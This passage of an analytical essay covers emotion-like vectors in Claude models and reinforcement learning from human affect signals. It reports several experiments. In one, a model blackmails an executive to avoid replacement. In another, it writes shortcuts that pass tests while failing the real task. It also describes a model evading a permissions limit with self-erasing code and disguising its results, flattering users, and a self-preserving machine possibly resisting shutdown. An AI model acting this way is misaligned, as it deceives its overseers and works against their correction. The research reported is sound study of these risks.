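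Researchers can measure how far the model's activity lies along the vector at a given moment. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity, then observe how its behaviour changes.

The emotion vectors differ most along a dimension that correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and next most along one that correlates with ratings of arousal (0.66). Anthropic's researchers treat this as a sanity check rather than a discovery, which seems right, because the method began with human emotion words. *Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* (2026), a commentary on the study, compares the model to someone without taste buds who has read a hundred articles about Chinese cooking and can tell Sichuan dishes from Cantonese ones.

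### Meaning and wording

A vector found in this way might respond only to emotional words, such as "tears" or "panic". To test this, the researchers gave the model messages in which a user reports taking the painkiller Tylenol for back pain. They changed only the dose and measured the vectors' activity just before the model replied. The doses ranged from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so. A bigger number isn't frightening in itself, so the model must have combined the number with the name of the drug.

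In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and wants help getting more Tylenol. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 milligrams with one of 8,000. The two messages looked much alike in the early layers of the network, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose. The user is cheerful in both messages, so the fear-like activity reflects an assessment of the danger rather than the user's mood.

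Anthropic's researchers also compared the emotion vectors' readings at the end of a user's message with those at the start of the model's reply. Across eight messages, including one from a man who had put his savings into a cryptocurrency and one from someone ignoring chest pains, the readings were only weakly correlated (0.11). The "loving" vector rose before the reply in every case. The readings at the start of the reply predicted its emotional tone better than those from the user's message did.

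These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's emotional language only reproduces words that often occur together. They show that the model recognises when fear or kindness would be appropriate, as a competent novelist does. The steering experiments address the separate question of whether this recognition affects the model's decisions.

### Preferences between activities

The first of these experiments tested which activities the model said it would prefer. The researchers wrote 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people of their savings. They offered the model every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices, and converted the results into Elo scores. These scores are used to rank chess players, who gain points by beating opponents, especially strong ones. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into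 tables scored 1,374 and the fraud scored 583.

Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), while those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74). These correlations could arise simply because pleasant activities are both popular and described in pleasant terms. To test this, the researchers steered the model as it read the descriptions of half the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, while steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

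On the Elo scale used in chess, if two activities started with equal ratings, the model would choose one over the other about 77 percent of the time after its rating rose by 212 points, and about 15 percent of the time after it fell by 303. The researchers tested 35 vectors in all. The more strongly a vector had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more steering with it changed those preferences (r = 0.85).

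This is good evidence that the vectors influence choice, but weaker evidence that the model wants anything, because it never had to carry out its choices. Steering might also change how the model interprets an activity. A person who reads "format data into tables" in a hostile mood may imagine a more unpleasant task than someone in a good mood would.

### Blackmail and cheating

The next experiments tested the model's behavior. In the first, the model played Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 percent of trials across a set of such scenarios, though the released model rarely does this.

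The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, which shows that the model uses it for other people's emotions. Its activation then rose sharply while the model reasoned about its own position, with seven minutes left, and chose blackmail. It fell back when the model returned to ordinary emails. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that blackmail rose from 22 percent to 72 percent when the researchers steered the model towards desperation, and fell to zero when they steered it towards calm.

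Other emotions had more complicated effects. A moderate amount of "anger" made blackmail more common, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Something like anxiety was apparently holding the model back, much as Damasio thinks a bodily alarm holds people back from a bad deal.

The second test used programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly. In one, the model had to add up a list of numbers faster than was possible. It found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would give wrong answers on lists without that property. The "desperate" vector was low during the first attempt, rose after each failure, spiked as the model considered cheating and dropped once the shortcut had passed. *Anthropic Found the Knob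 Behind You Are Absolutely Right* reports that steering with this vector raised the rate of cheating from about 5 percent to about 70 percent. Steering with "calm" lowered it.

Sutskever compared human emotion to a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, and this rise and fall resembles one. But the vector fell when the model cheated successfully, so it seems to have tracked progress towards passing the tests, not towards completing the real task. A person who cares only about getting a form approved may likewise feel the same relief whether the form is true or false.

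When Anthropic's researchers weakened the model's "calm" vector, it cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters and open talk of cheating. Strengthening the "desperate" vector increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning was orderly and showed no emotion. This is perhaps the most worrying result for anyone who has to supervise a model, because someone reading only the text would have had no warning in those cases.

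*Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* reports that strengthening the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to flatter users, for instance by going along with a belief that a dead grandfather was sending messages through flickering lights. Weakening those vectors reduced the flattery but made the replies harsh.

### Functional emotions and human emotions

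Anthropic's researchers call this "functional emotions", a term that leaves open whether the model feels anything. They also found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. The vectors mostly concern the passage the model is reading or about to write. If Claude breaks off from a tax question to write a story about a frightened child, the "afraid" vector may rise during the story and subside afterwards. The model can still draw on the emotional content of earlier text, so something like a mood could persist indirectly.

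The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think even the term "functional emotions" overstates what Claude has. In their view, emotions serve both to interpret a situation and to reorganise how a creature deals with it. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for the whole episode. They accept that Claude does some interpreting, but argue that its emotion vectors affect the output only as any other feature of the context would, without narrowing attention or lastingly changing how the model handles new information. They conclude that the vectors are more like learned concepts of emotions than emotions themselves.

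Goldenberg and Gross may be too quick to rule out reorganisation. In a language model, the weight that each earlier word receives depends on the current activity, so adding an emotion vector could in principle narrow what the model attends to, and researchers could measure this. Goldenberg and Gross also say that an emotion needs neither a body nor conscious feeling, and give a crowd's fear as an example of an emotion that belongs to no single body. If they are right, a future model could have emotions in the full sense, and whether it was conscious would still be an open question.

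### The situational-context objection

The vectors might also be tracking something other than emotion. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that a model may represent kinds of situation, such as having few options left, being watched, or being about to do something irreversible. People use emotional language to describe these situations, so a search that starts from emotion words will find directions that partly match them. On this hypothesis, the model's representation of an agent running out of options drives the cheating. The "desperate" vector would be a proxy for that representation, and steering with it would work only where the two overlap.

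Peiris draws the evidence from Anthropic's system card (a published report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Sonnet 4.5. Three findings seem to fit badly with a simple story about emotions:

- Vectors for positive emotions made some destructive actions more likely, and vectors for negative emotions made them less likely. Yet desperation, a negative emotion, came before cheating.
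- A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for the emotion "paranoia".
- When the model faced a statement that could not be proved, "desperate" rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong.

None of this is very strange if the vectors do represent emotions. Paranoid people and perfectionists both check things twice. Two unpleasant emotions can push people in opposite directions, as guilt and shame do. People are also often satisfied with wrong answers, as the young Kahneman was with his assessments of officer candidates. Peiris has a better argument about the method. Desperate characters in stories nearly always have few options, so averaging over those stories cannot separate desperation from having few options.

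Peiris proposes a test that applies both the emotion vectors and a sparse autoencoder to the same events. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activity into many separate features without starting from a list of emotions. The system card describes episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. In one, it got around a limit on its permissions with code that then erased itself, and in another it widened a margin of error to make its result look less suspicious. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but the system card gives no readings from the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors were flat while the concealment features were strongly active, then what matters for safety in those episodes would lie outside the emotion vectors. If both moved together, the emotional interpretation would be better supported.

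The second half of the test reverses this. Researchers have emotion readings for the cheating episodes but no features, so Peiris suggests adding the features and checking whether those connected with cheating became active before the "desperate" vector rose or at the same moment. If they did, desperation would look like a by-product.

The first half would be very useful in practice, because a flat reading would show that an emotion-based monitor can miss deliberate concealment. It wouldn't show that desperation plays no part in cheating, since people, too, sometimes deceive coolly and sometimes desperately. The timing test seems weaker. A walker has to recognise a cliff edge before she can fear it, so if the vector did work like an emotion, one would expect the model to represent its situation first. A sharper experiment might steer the model with the "desperate" vector after removing everything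 it shares with the situation features.

### Steering other models and agents

Outsiders can't repeat the steering experiments on Claude because Anthropic keeps the model's connection strengths private, but they can try the method on open models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that all nine small models tested responded to emotion steering in the expected direction. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues steered an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps. One part of the agent made plans, another judged the plans and chose the final answer, and a third did the work. All three were based on the model Qwen3-8B.

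Sun and colleagues varied valence (how pleasant a state is), arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control) rather than named emotions, each on a scale from −10 to 10. Success usually followed an inverted U, with moderate settings better than extreme ones. The agent did best with valence at −3, arousal at +3 or dominance at +3, which improved its success rate over a neutral setting by 16, 17 and 28 percent respectively. In separate tests on the model alone, a mildly unpleasant state cut the probability of harmful, biased or made-up output by about half.

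People also tend to perform best at moderate levels of arousal, so the pattern resembles the human one. The gains may be overstated, because Sun and colleagues compared the best of several settings with neutral, and the best of several will look good partly by luck. As a check, they also steered with randomly chosen features on a logic test. Performance varied about 70 percent less than with the emotional features, which suggests that the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the agent.

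In other models that suspicion is harder to dismiss. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, steered more than 20 small models in games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. Emotion vectors shifted the models' choices a good deal, but random vectors shifted them about as far. In the smallest Llama model, for example, the average shift was 39 percent of the possible range with emotion vectors and 40 percent with random ones. Unlike the random vectors, the emotion vectors had a slight tendency to push choices the way human emotions do, though not in some models. Letting the models reason step by step before choosing made the shifts larger in 18 of 23 models.

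Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed the emotion directions from two small models that were judging whether tweets were positive or negative. For comparison, they also removed random directions in a way that changed the models' activity by a similar amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing the random ones. On film reviews, the extra loss was smaller and could have been due to chance. Khan and colleagues say their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

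Steering is also an artificial way to arouse an emotion. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a more natural one, having models imagine an emotional scene before playing the Iowa gambling task, the card game on which Damasio's patients failed. On average, the emotion made no significant difference, but anger made some models less sensitive to penalties and quicker to settle on a few decks before trying the rest. So a conversation that makes a user angry probably won't affect models' decisions in general, but it may affect those of particular models, and developers would have to test for this.

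### What is left of step 2

If an emotion has to be felt, these experiments don't bear on the claim in step 2 that AI systems have no emotions. But if an emotion is a state that arises in fitting circumstances and changes what a system prefers and does, that claim is too simple, at least for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The claim that AI systems have lived through nothing is easier to defend, because Claude learned about desperation from text that other people wrote, not from an experience such as being evicted.

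Giving up part of step 2 doesn't make the model's decisions more trustworthy. Stewart objects that an AI system has nothing at stake. In the blackmail test, the model acted as though it had a great deal at stake, and the more its internal activity resembled desperation, the worse it behaved. A hospital choosing between the calm and desperate versions of the same model should choose the calm one, even if the desperate one was more like a person.

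Some affect can improve a model's decisions, so the model with the least affect isn't necessarily the best. Nervousness restrained the blackmail, and users need an adviser that has a fear-like response to 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that an emotion can fit or fail to fit a situation, though it can't be true or false as a belief can. People come to trust a colleague's reactions after many years of seeing them fit the situation. Zare argues that current models can't earn trust this way because they lack a body with something at stake, a continuous history and a sense of self that ties the history to lasting values. Developers can at least adjust a model's tendencies. Post-training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more "gloomy" and "reflective" and less "enthusiastic" and "exasperated", and Anthropic suggests choosing training text that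 shows people coping well under pressure.

Nobody can measure a judge's anger before sentencing, but a company could record a model's "desperate" vector as it works and call in a person when the reading spikes. Anthropic proposes this kind of monitoring and warns against training models to hide emotional language, since they might learn to conceal the state without losing it. The reliability of such monitoring depends on the answer to Peiris's question. If a model can deceive its users while every emotion vector stays flat, the absence of a spike would be no evidence that it is being honest.

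## Training machines on human affect signals

A machine's own emotion-like states can lead it astray, as the blackmail test showed, but it doesn't have to judge by them. Developers can instead measure how people react to situations and train the machine on those measurements. According to the main counterargument, this gives the machine the information that emotion carries without requiring it to feel anything. The procedure has four steps:

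1. Record an affect signal, such as a driver's pulse, together with the situation at that moment.
2. Train a model to predict the signal from the situation.
3. Use the prediction as part of the reward while a machine learns its task.
4. Let the machine act with no person attached.

The machine can keep training without a person because a model of human reactions can estimate responses to situations that nobody has faced. Once the model has learned that blind bends make drivers tense, it can estimate how tense a new one would make them, and the machine can practise on thousands of such bends.

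### Mixing task reward with predicted affect

McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, combine the two kinds of reward with a simple formula:

r̂ = λr + (1 − λ)r̃

Here r is the task reward, such as a reward for speed, and r̃ is the predicted affect, from 0 for a very stressed driver to 1 for a calm one. The weight λ ranges from 0, where only the driver's calm counts, to 1, where only the task counts.

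Suppose a car is approaching a sharp bend beside a wall and has three choices, with invented scores:

| Choice | Task reward r | Predicted calm r̃ | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bend fast | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.375 | 0.20 |
| Slow down | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Stop | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The car takes the bend fast with the task reward alone and stops with predicted affect alone. Slowing down has the highest combined reward when λ is between about 0.17 and 0.56.

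This simplifies the problem. A real learner tries to maximise its future rewards, not just the next one, so it could discover the danger without any affect signal. If one fast bend in ten ends in a crash that loses 10 points, taking bends fast scores an average of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.19, which is worse than slowing down. But the car has to crash to learn this, while the predicted pulse signals the danger on the first approach.

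*Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such formulas. It argues that an organism's needs can't be reduced to a weighted sum, because the organism has to monitor and meet each one separately. Someone who is suffocating can't make up for it by eating. In the formula, though, a large enough task reward outweighs any amount of alarm. If taking the bend fast earned 3 points, it would score highest at λ = 0.25 even if the predicted calm were zero. Designers could fix this by ruling out any choice that would terrify a driver. McDuff and Kapoor chose a weighted sum for simplicity, and they accept that the best way to combine the rewards may be more complicated.

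### Pulse signals from drivers

McDuff and Kapoor recruited four licensed drivers, each with at least seven years' experience, to drive a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps. Each drove for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. When people are startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the extremities to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse wave in the finger shrinks. In one recording, the wave began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

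The researchers then trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view of the road. They used the first three quarters of each recording for training and the rest for testing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the driver. Random guesses had errors about 0.21 higher on average, but a program that always guessed the driver's average pulse wave size would have been harder to beat.

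Next, the car learned to drive by itself, with the network's predictions as part of its reward. Its three separate tasks were to keep its speed up, get far from its starting point and reach a goal. A crash ended the attempt and took away 10 points. In all three tasks, the car learned faster with a suitable mix of rewards than with either reward alone, and it lasted longer before crashing than with the task reward alone. Intermediate weights such as λ = 0.25 worked best. When λ was very low, the car avoided crashes by hardly moving.

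McDuff and Kapoor also tried fading out the affect signal, so that it supplied the whole reward on the first attempt and only about 1 percent by the hundredth. The car trained this way lasted even longer without crashing than one with a constant λ of 0.25. The signal seems to have been useful mostly early in training.

The network might have learned only to measure the distance to the nearest wall, which a cheap sensor can do without any drivers. To check, the researchers replaced the predicted pulse with a reward based on the exact distance. The car did worse, possibly because the pulse also reflected other dangers, such as turning at high speed. But they tested only one distance rule, and a better one might have performed as well as the predicted pulse.

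Most of the reported results come from a network trained on a single driver, a 31-year-old man whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict. It is impressive that such a rough signal helped, but the maze was also an easy test, because the main danger was a collision, and almost every driver tenses up at the prospect of one. McDuff and Kapoor stress that they used the predicted pulse only as a sign of situations that arouse people, not as a model of human biology.

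### Brain signals and robot arms

More recent studies use brain signals, which might show whether a person thinks a machine has just made a mistake. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people notice an error, their brains automatically produce a characteristic response called the error-related potential.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot, sometimes seeing it make mistakes. A network estimated p, the probability that a recording showed an error response. The researchers then added this feedback to the task reward, with a weight w:

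total reward = task reward + w(0.5 − p)

If the network puts the probability that the person saw an error at 0.9, the feedback is −0.4. With a weight of 0.3, the robot loses 0.12 points. If the probability is 0.5, the output favors neither answer and the feedback is zero.

The learner was a simulated robot arm with seven joints, which had to move an object to a goal without hitting obstacles. Its success depended heavily on the weight:

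| Weight w | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

At a weight of 0.5, the arm had the fewest collisions but also the fewest successes, much like the car that hardly moved. The results varied so widely around these averages that small differences between weights may be due to chance.

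The best weight also depends on the set-up. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) used recordings from the same 12 people, a similar task and a slightly different feedback formula. Of the weights they tried (0.1, 0.4 and 0.7), 0.7 worked best. Late in training, the arm succeeded 39 percent of the time with brain feedback, never with the task reward alone, and 54 percent of the time with a detailed, hand-designed reward. The brain signal therefore provided much of the benefit of a hand-designed reward, even though the network classified most people's recordings with only 70 to 90 percent accuracy.

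In both studies, the researchers replayed recordings from 12 people while the simulated arm learned, but those people had been watching a real robot in an earlier experiment. Neither paper explains how their reactions to the real robot's mistakes came to coincide with the simulated arm's mistakes. Without that explanation, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the observers' judgement.

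### Blood flow and satisfaction

A group at Tufts University uses functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow in the front of the brain. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (Santaniello, Russell and colleagues, 2025), 25 people watched or controlled a simulated robot arm, a lunar lander or the game Flappy Bird. The researchers then tested whether programs could estimate from the blood flow how well the robot or game character was performing.

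The researchers scored the programs by F1, a measure that balances false alarms against misses and is 100 percent for a perfect program. When the programs had to distinguish two levels of performance, the average score was 67 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With three levels, it was 46 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. For people whose data was not used in training, the two-level scores fell to between 44 and 54 percent, about as good as guessing. Further training on a fifth of the new person's data raised them to between 52 and 57 percent. Blood flow responds after a delay of five to seven seconds, so it can be hard to tell which action caused a reaction. Some participants said that watching the lander and the bird was boring.

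In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), the group then trained a simulated arm with recordings from 21 people, each paired with the robot movements that the person had been watching or controlling. This avoids the matching problem in the EEG studies. Adding the brain signal to the reward made almost no difference, but the arm learned faster when the researchers used the signal early in training to adjust the arm's estimates of how good each action was. When they corrupted the signal, the gains shrank, which is good evidence that the signal was responsible for them.

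The signal may not have reflected the participants' opinions. The researchers trained the decoding programs to predict whether the robot's movement was close to optimal, using labels they already had. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that a participant might have judged the movement differently. A developer with such labels could also train the robot on them directly.

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used people's own opinions as labels. Ten participants looked at computer-generated images and said whether each one satisfied them. A program predicted their answers from their EEG with about 81 percent accuracy. When it detected dissatisfaction, an AI model rewrote the request and the system produced another image. The system did not learn from the feedback, so the study covers only the first half of the procedure.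 It could still help people who can't easily speak or type.

### From toy tasks to grave decisions

In most of these tasks, an observer can see a mistake within seconds, which is usually not possible with grave decisions. When a doctor recommends stopping a patient's chemotherapy, nobody in the room can see whether the advice is right, so nobody's brain has a visible error to react to. Good advice may frighten the patient just as much as bad advice.

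The participants were also small groups of mostly young, healthy people sitting in front of a screen, with almost nothing at stake. The signals from a real patient, her husband and her doctor might be much stronger, but they could also conflict, and these studies include no formula for deciding whose alarm should count most.

Zhang and colleagues discarded every trial in which a participant rated the image differently when asked again. This made the data cleaner, but it also removed the wavering that people often show in grave decisions. An accuracy of 81 percent is also easier to accept when a mistake means an unnecessary second picture than when it means an unnecessary operation.

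The method may be more useful for the parts of serious work that resemble the maze. Surgeons probably tense up as an instrument nears an artery, and a surgical robot that learned from their pulses might become careful there without first cutting one. That would make the robot safer during an operation but wouldn't help it decide whether the patient should have the operation.

### Ratings as an affect signal

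The post-training of language models is one version of the procedure. It already operates at very large scale and needs no sensors, because the recorded signal is a rater's choice between two answers. Li and colleagues describe this training as learning from emotional cues in human approval.

A rater's choice between two answers is a coarse signal because it conveys at most one bit of information, however strongly the rater feels. It also reflects affect only partly, since a rater may prefer an answer because she finds it moving or because she has checked its arithmetic.

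Li and colleagues object that the model never finds out whether its comfort helped. They also say that training on average preferences makes models emotionally uniform. If 60 percent of raters like brisk advice and 40 percent like gentle advice, a model that aims for the highest average score may be brisk with everybody. They add that the ratings tie the model to the emotional norms of the raters' time and culture. A condolence message that seemed tactful to those raters might seem cold to a family elsewhere.

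In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) proposes recording brain activity as well as ratings during training to make the signal richer. Donoso argues that all voluntary actions, including ratings, originate in brain activity, so the brain must contain information that the rating leaves out. The paper is theoretical, and the fNIRS results show how hard it is to extract even a simple verdict from a new person's brain.

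Recording a rater's reactions in more detail wouldn't necessarily reveal more about what she values. A blunt medical answer might briefly irritate her before she decides that she would rather know the truth. Her rating reflects that decision, while a brain recording might mostly pick up the irritation. For serious questions, a considered rating could be a better guide than a faster, more detailed signal.

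### A machine with needs of its own

Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, propose almost the opposite approach. They note that people usually define machine intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask "whose goals?" They would give a machine the overriding goal of preserving itself, with a vulnerable body that it has to keep within safe limits, as an animal does. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains that the body could be made of soft material with sensors, so that the machine could detect and repair a cut in its "skin". Man and Damasio hope such a machine would discover its own values and might come to care about what it does.

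A need alone doesn't seem to be enough for feeling. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026) observes that people don't readily attribute feelings to a robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery. But the proposal also predicts that such machines would work better in a wider range of environments, which can be tested whether or not they feel anything.

In *Need is All You Need*, Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) ran such a test with a network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The learning rate controls how quickly the network changes in response to data. Digits from 5 to 9 could raise this rate, and digits from 0 to 4 could lower it. At regular intervals, the network tested which learning rate would give better results on the images it had just seen, then "ingested" or rejected the current digit accordingly.

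While the digit labels stayed fixed, this network was slightly less accurate than one with a constant learning rate. The researchers then swapped labels, so that, for example, every 0 counted as a 9. When they did this after every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the network with a "need" kept improving.

The result shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the world is changing quickly, but it is weaker evidence that vulnerability helps. A network could run the same test on its learning rate without depending on which digit comes up, and it might do better because it could move the rate in either direction each time. In the published algorithm, the network's guess about the digit also determines which way the rate moves, so misreading a digit doesn't seem to harm the network the way eating a poisonous mushroom harms an animal. Man and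 colleagues compared their network with constant and randomly changing learning rates, but not with standard methods for adjusting the rate.

### From self-preservation to care

A machine that looks after itself could endanger people. Man and Damasio suggest preventing this by linking the machine's feelings to those of others. Yoshida and Man (2025) tested this idea in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. Each agent's energy was either high or low, and at each step high energy had a 10 percent chance of dropping to low. The agent that could reach food could eat it or pass it to its partner.

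When only its own energy mattered, the agent rarely shared. Letting it observe its partner's energy made no real difference. It learned to share only when the researchers added half of the partner's need to its own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

D measures need, and the agent earns a reward by reducing it. An agent's need is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. If an agent with high energy passes food to a partner with low energy, the partner's need falls by about 2.94, which adds 1.47 to the agent's reward. Passing food also gives the agent a one-in-ten chance of running low, which lowers its reward by 0.29 on average. Over one step, the agent therefore gains about 1.18 by sharing. Without the link to its partner, it would lose 0.29 on average.

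In the experiment, knowing about the partner's distress wasn't enough to make the agent help. The agent also needed a motive, but the experiment doesn't show that this motive has to involve a machine's own survival. Training on borrowed affect signals can supply one, because the machine earns part of its reward by reducing people's distress. The experiment's equation has much the same form as the formula for mixing rewards. If the researchers had removed the agent's own need from the equation, the agent would have had every reason to share. It would also soon have starved, but a machine that people keep charged doesn't have this problem.

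*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, 2025) argues that care could also develop from self-preservation. A vulnerable machine would have reason to keep its options open, and to protect other agents because they can help it do so. It would also learn to avoid drastic steps it couldn't undo. The paper names elder care as one use for such machines.

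Elderly care is a difficult case for this argument. A frail woman with dementia can do little to help a robot survive, so a robot that protected people only because they helped it survive might have no reason to protect her. Stewart has the same worry about calculated kindness. Christov-Moore and colleagues also suggest linking the machine's internal state directly to other people's distress. This would give the robot a reason to protect her, but it is the same kind of link that Yoshida and Man had to build in.

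They acknowledge that a machine with a drive to preserve itself might resist being switched off, but reply that a powerful machine with no stake in the world could be even more dangerous. Such a machine might be careless about the world, but it would have no interest of its own to defend against the people trying to correct it.

### Whether a stake improves decisions

A machine trained on human affect signals can learn which situations alarm people, and roughly how much, but this training doesn't give it anything to lose. When McDuff and Kapoor's simulated car hit a wall, it lost points and started again, while a real driver might have been seriously injured.

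This difference could affect the quality of decisions when conditions change. A model trained on old recordings has no information about a new danger, whereas a robot that can be damaged will detect some new dangers when they damage it. But the damage provides information only about threats to the robot's own body. If a medical robot gives a patient the wrong dose, the robot isn't harmed. To learn from the mistake, it needs information about the patient, which it can use whether or not it has a stake of its own.

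Having a stake in a decision can also bias it, as when a judge hears a case involving a relative. A rescue robot that feared heat might protect itself well but be slow to enter a burning house. Its designers could make it give more weight to the people inside, but then those people's needs would guide the decision, and the robot would have to overcome its own fear.

None of these experiments compares a machine with needs of its own to one trained on human affect signals, so they don't show which would decide better. So far they give little reason to think that a machine making decisions about people would do better if it had needs of its own. Someone who agrees with Susienka might still want a decision-maker that is vulnerable as people are, however well the alternatives perform. A robot that has to look after its skin and battery would be vulnerable in a sense, but it would share very little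 of what a patient stands to lose.

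## How training on affect signals goes wrong

Training on affect signals works only if the measurements show how people feel and those feelings are a good guide to what will help them. Both conditions roughly held in McDuff and Kapoor's driving simulator, because a shrinking pulse wave was usually a sign of alarm, and people were usually alarmed because a wall was near. In most of life, either can fail. A machine that talks to people can also earn its reward by changing how they react without improving their situation.

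### Reading emotions from faces and pulses

People usually don't make the facial expression commonly thought to match their emotion, such as a scowl for anger. The review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports a meta-analysis of 76 studies, with 4,487 participants, that compared people's faces with other evidence of what they felt. The average correlation between the expected expression and the emotion was 0.31, and people made the expected face in only 22 percent of emotional episodes. Even for the emotion with the most reliable expression, the figure was 35 percent, so a program that detected anger only by scowls would miss most of it.

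Such a program would also raise false alarms, though nobody knows how many, because most studies don't report how often people make a facial expression without feeling the emotion linked to it. For instance, people can produce the smile that supposedly proves real happiness when they aren't happy.

Bodily signals don't distinguish emotions any better. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises during other emotions. Barrett et al. found no measurement of the body or brain, alone or in combination, that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. They acknowledge that current instruments may be too crude. But even with better instruments, researchers would need to know when somebody is angry before they could test a sensor for anger, and they usually find out by asking.

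Later studies of faces mostly agree. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) analysed 604 photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, such as a biker leaving a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. Of 13 emotions, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability. In *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, Hadza participants in Tanzania named the expected emotion no more often than chance for four of six standard faces. Most called a scowl angry, but some used the same word for a wrinkled nose, which is supposed to show disgust.

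*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides the strongest evidence on the other side. It found that facial movements carry information about at least 12 kinds of reported experience, based on 45,231 recordings that people in North America, Europe and Japan made of themselves watching emotional videos. The two sets of results are compatible, because a pattern that shows up across thousands of recordings can still be too weak to reveal what one person feels at one moment. Such a pattern could be useful to a machine that learns from averages but might not help one that has to respond to a particular patient.

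Wearable sensors have a similar problem outside the laboratory. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, compared smartwatch readings with the answers that 781 students gave to several short surveys a day for three months. The readings matched the students' answers fairly well for sleep and less well for tiredness. For most students, the watch's stress readings had little or no connection with reported stress. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that plain heart rate tracked reported stress better than the watch's own stress score, which added very little.

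One reply is to train on each person's own data. In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) first trained a network on more than two million ten-second pulse recordings from 22 people's smartwatches. The network then scored almost five times as high as simple baselines at recognising physical activity in new people, so it had learned something about pulses. But it could not beat naive baselines at telling when 24 new people had felt an intense emotion. Training on a person's own earlier days helped most, which agrees with the blood-flow studies at Tufts. Personal data can help with a watch that somebody wears for months, but not with a hospital system used on a patient for the first time.

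Another reply is that a reward doesn't need to identify which emotion a person feels. McDuff and Kapoor's car only needed a signal that the driver was tense. This is a fair answer for tasks where tension nearly always means danger. In other tasks, the reward also has to reflect whether a feeling is good or bad, and a racing pulse can come from excitement or fear. Asking people whether they liked something avoids this problem, which is one reason developers of language models rely on ratings.

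### Ratings that rewarded flattery

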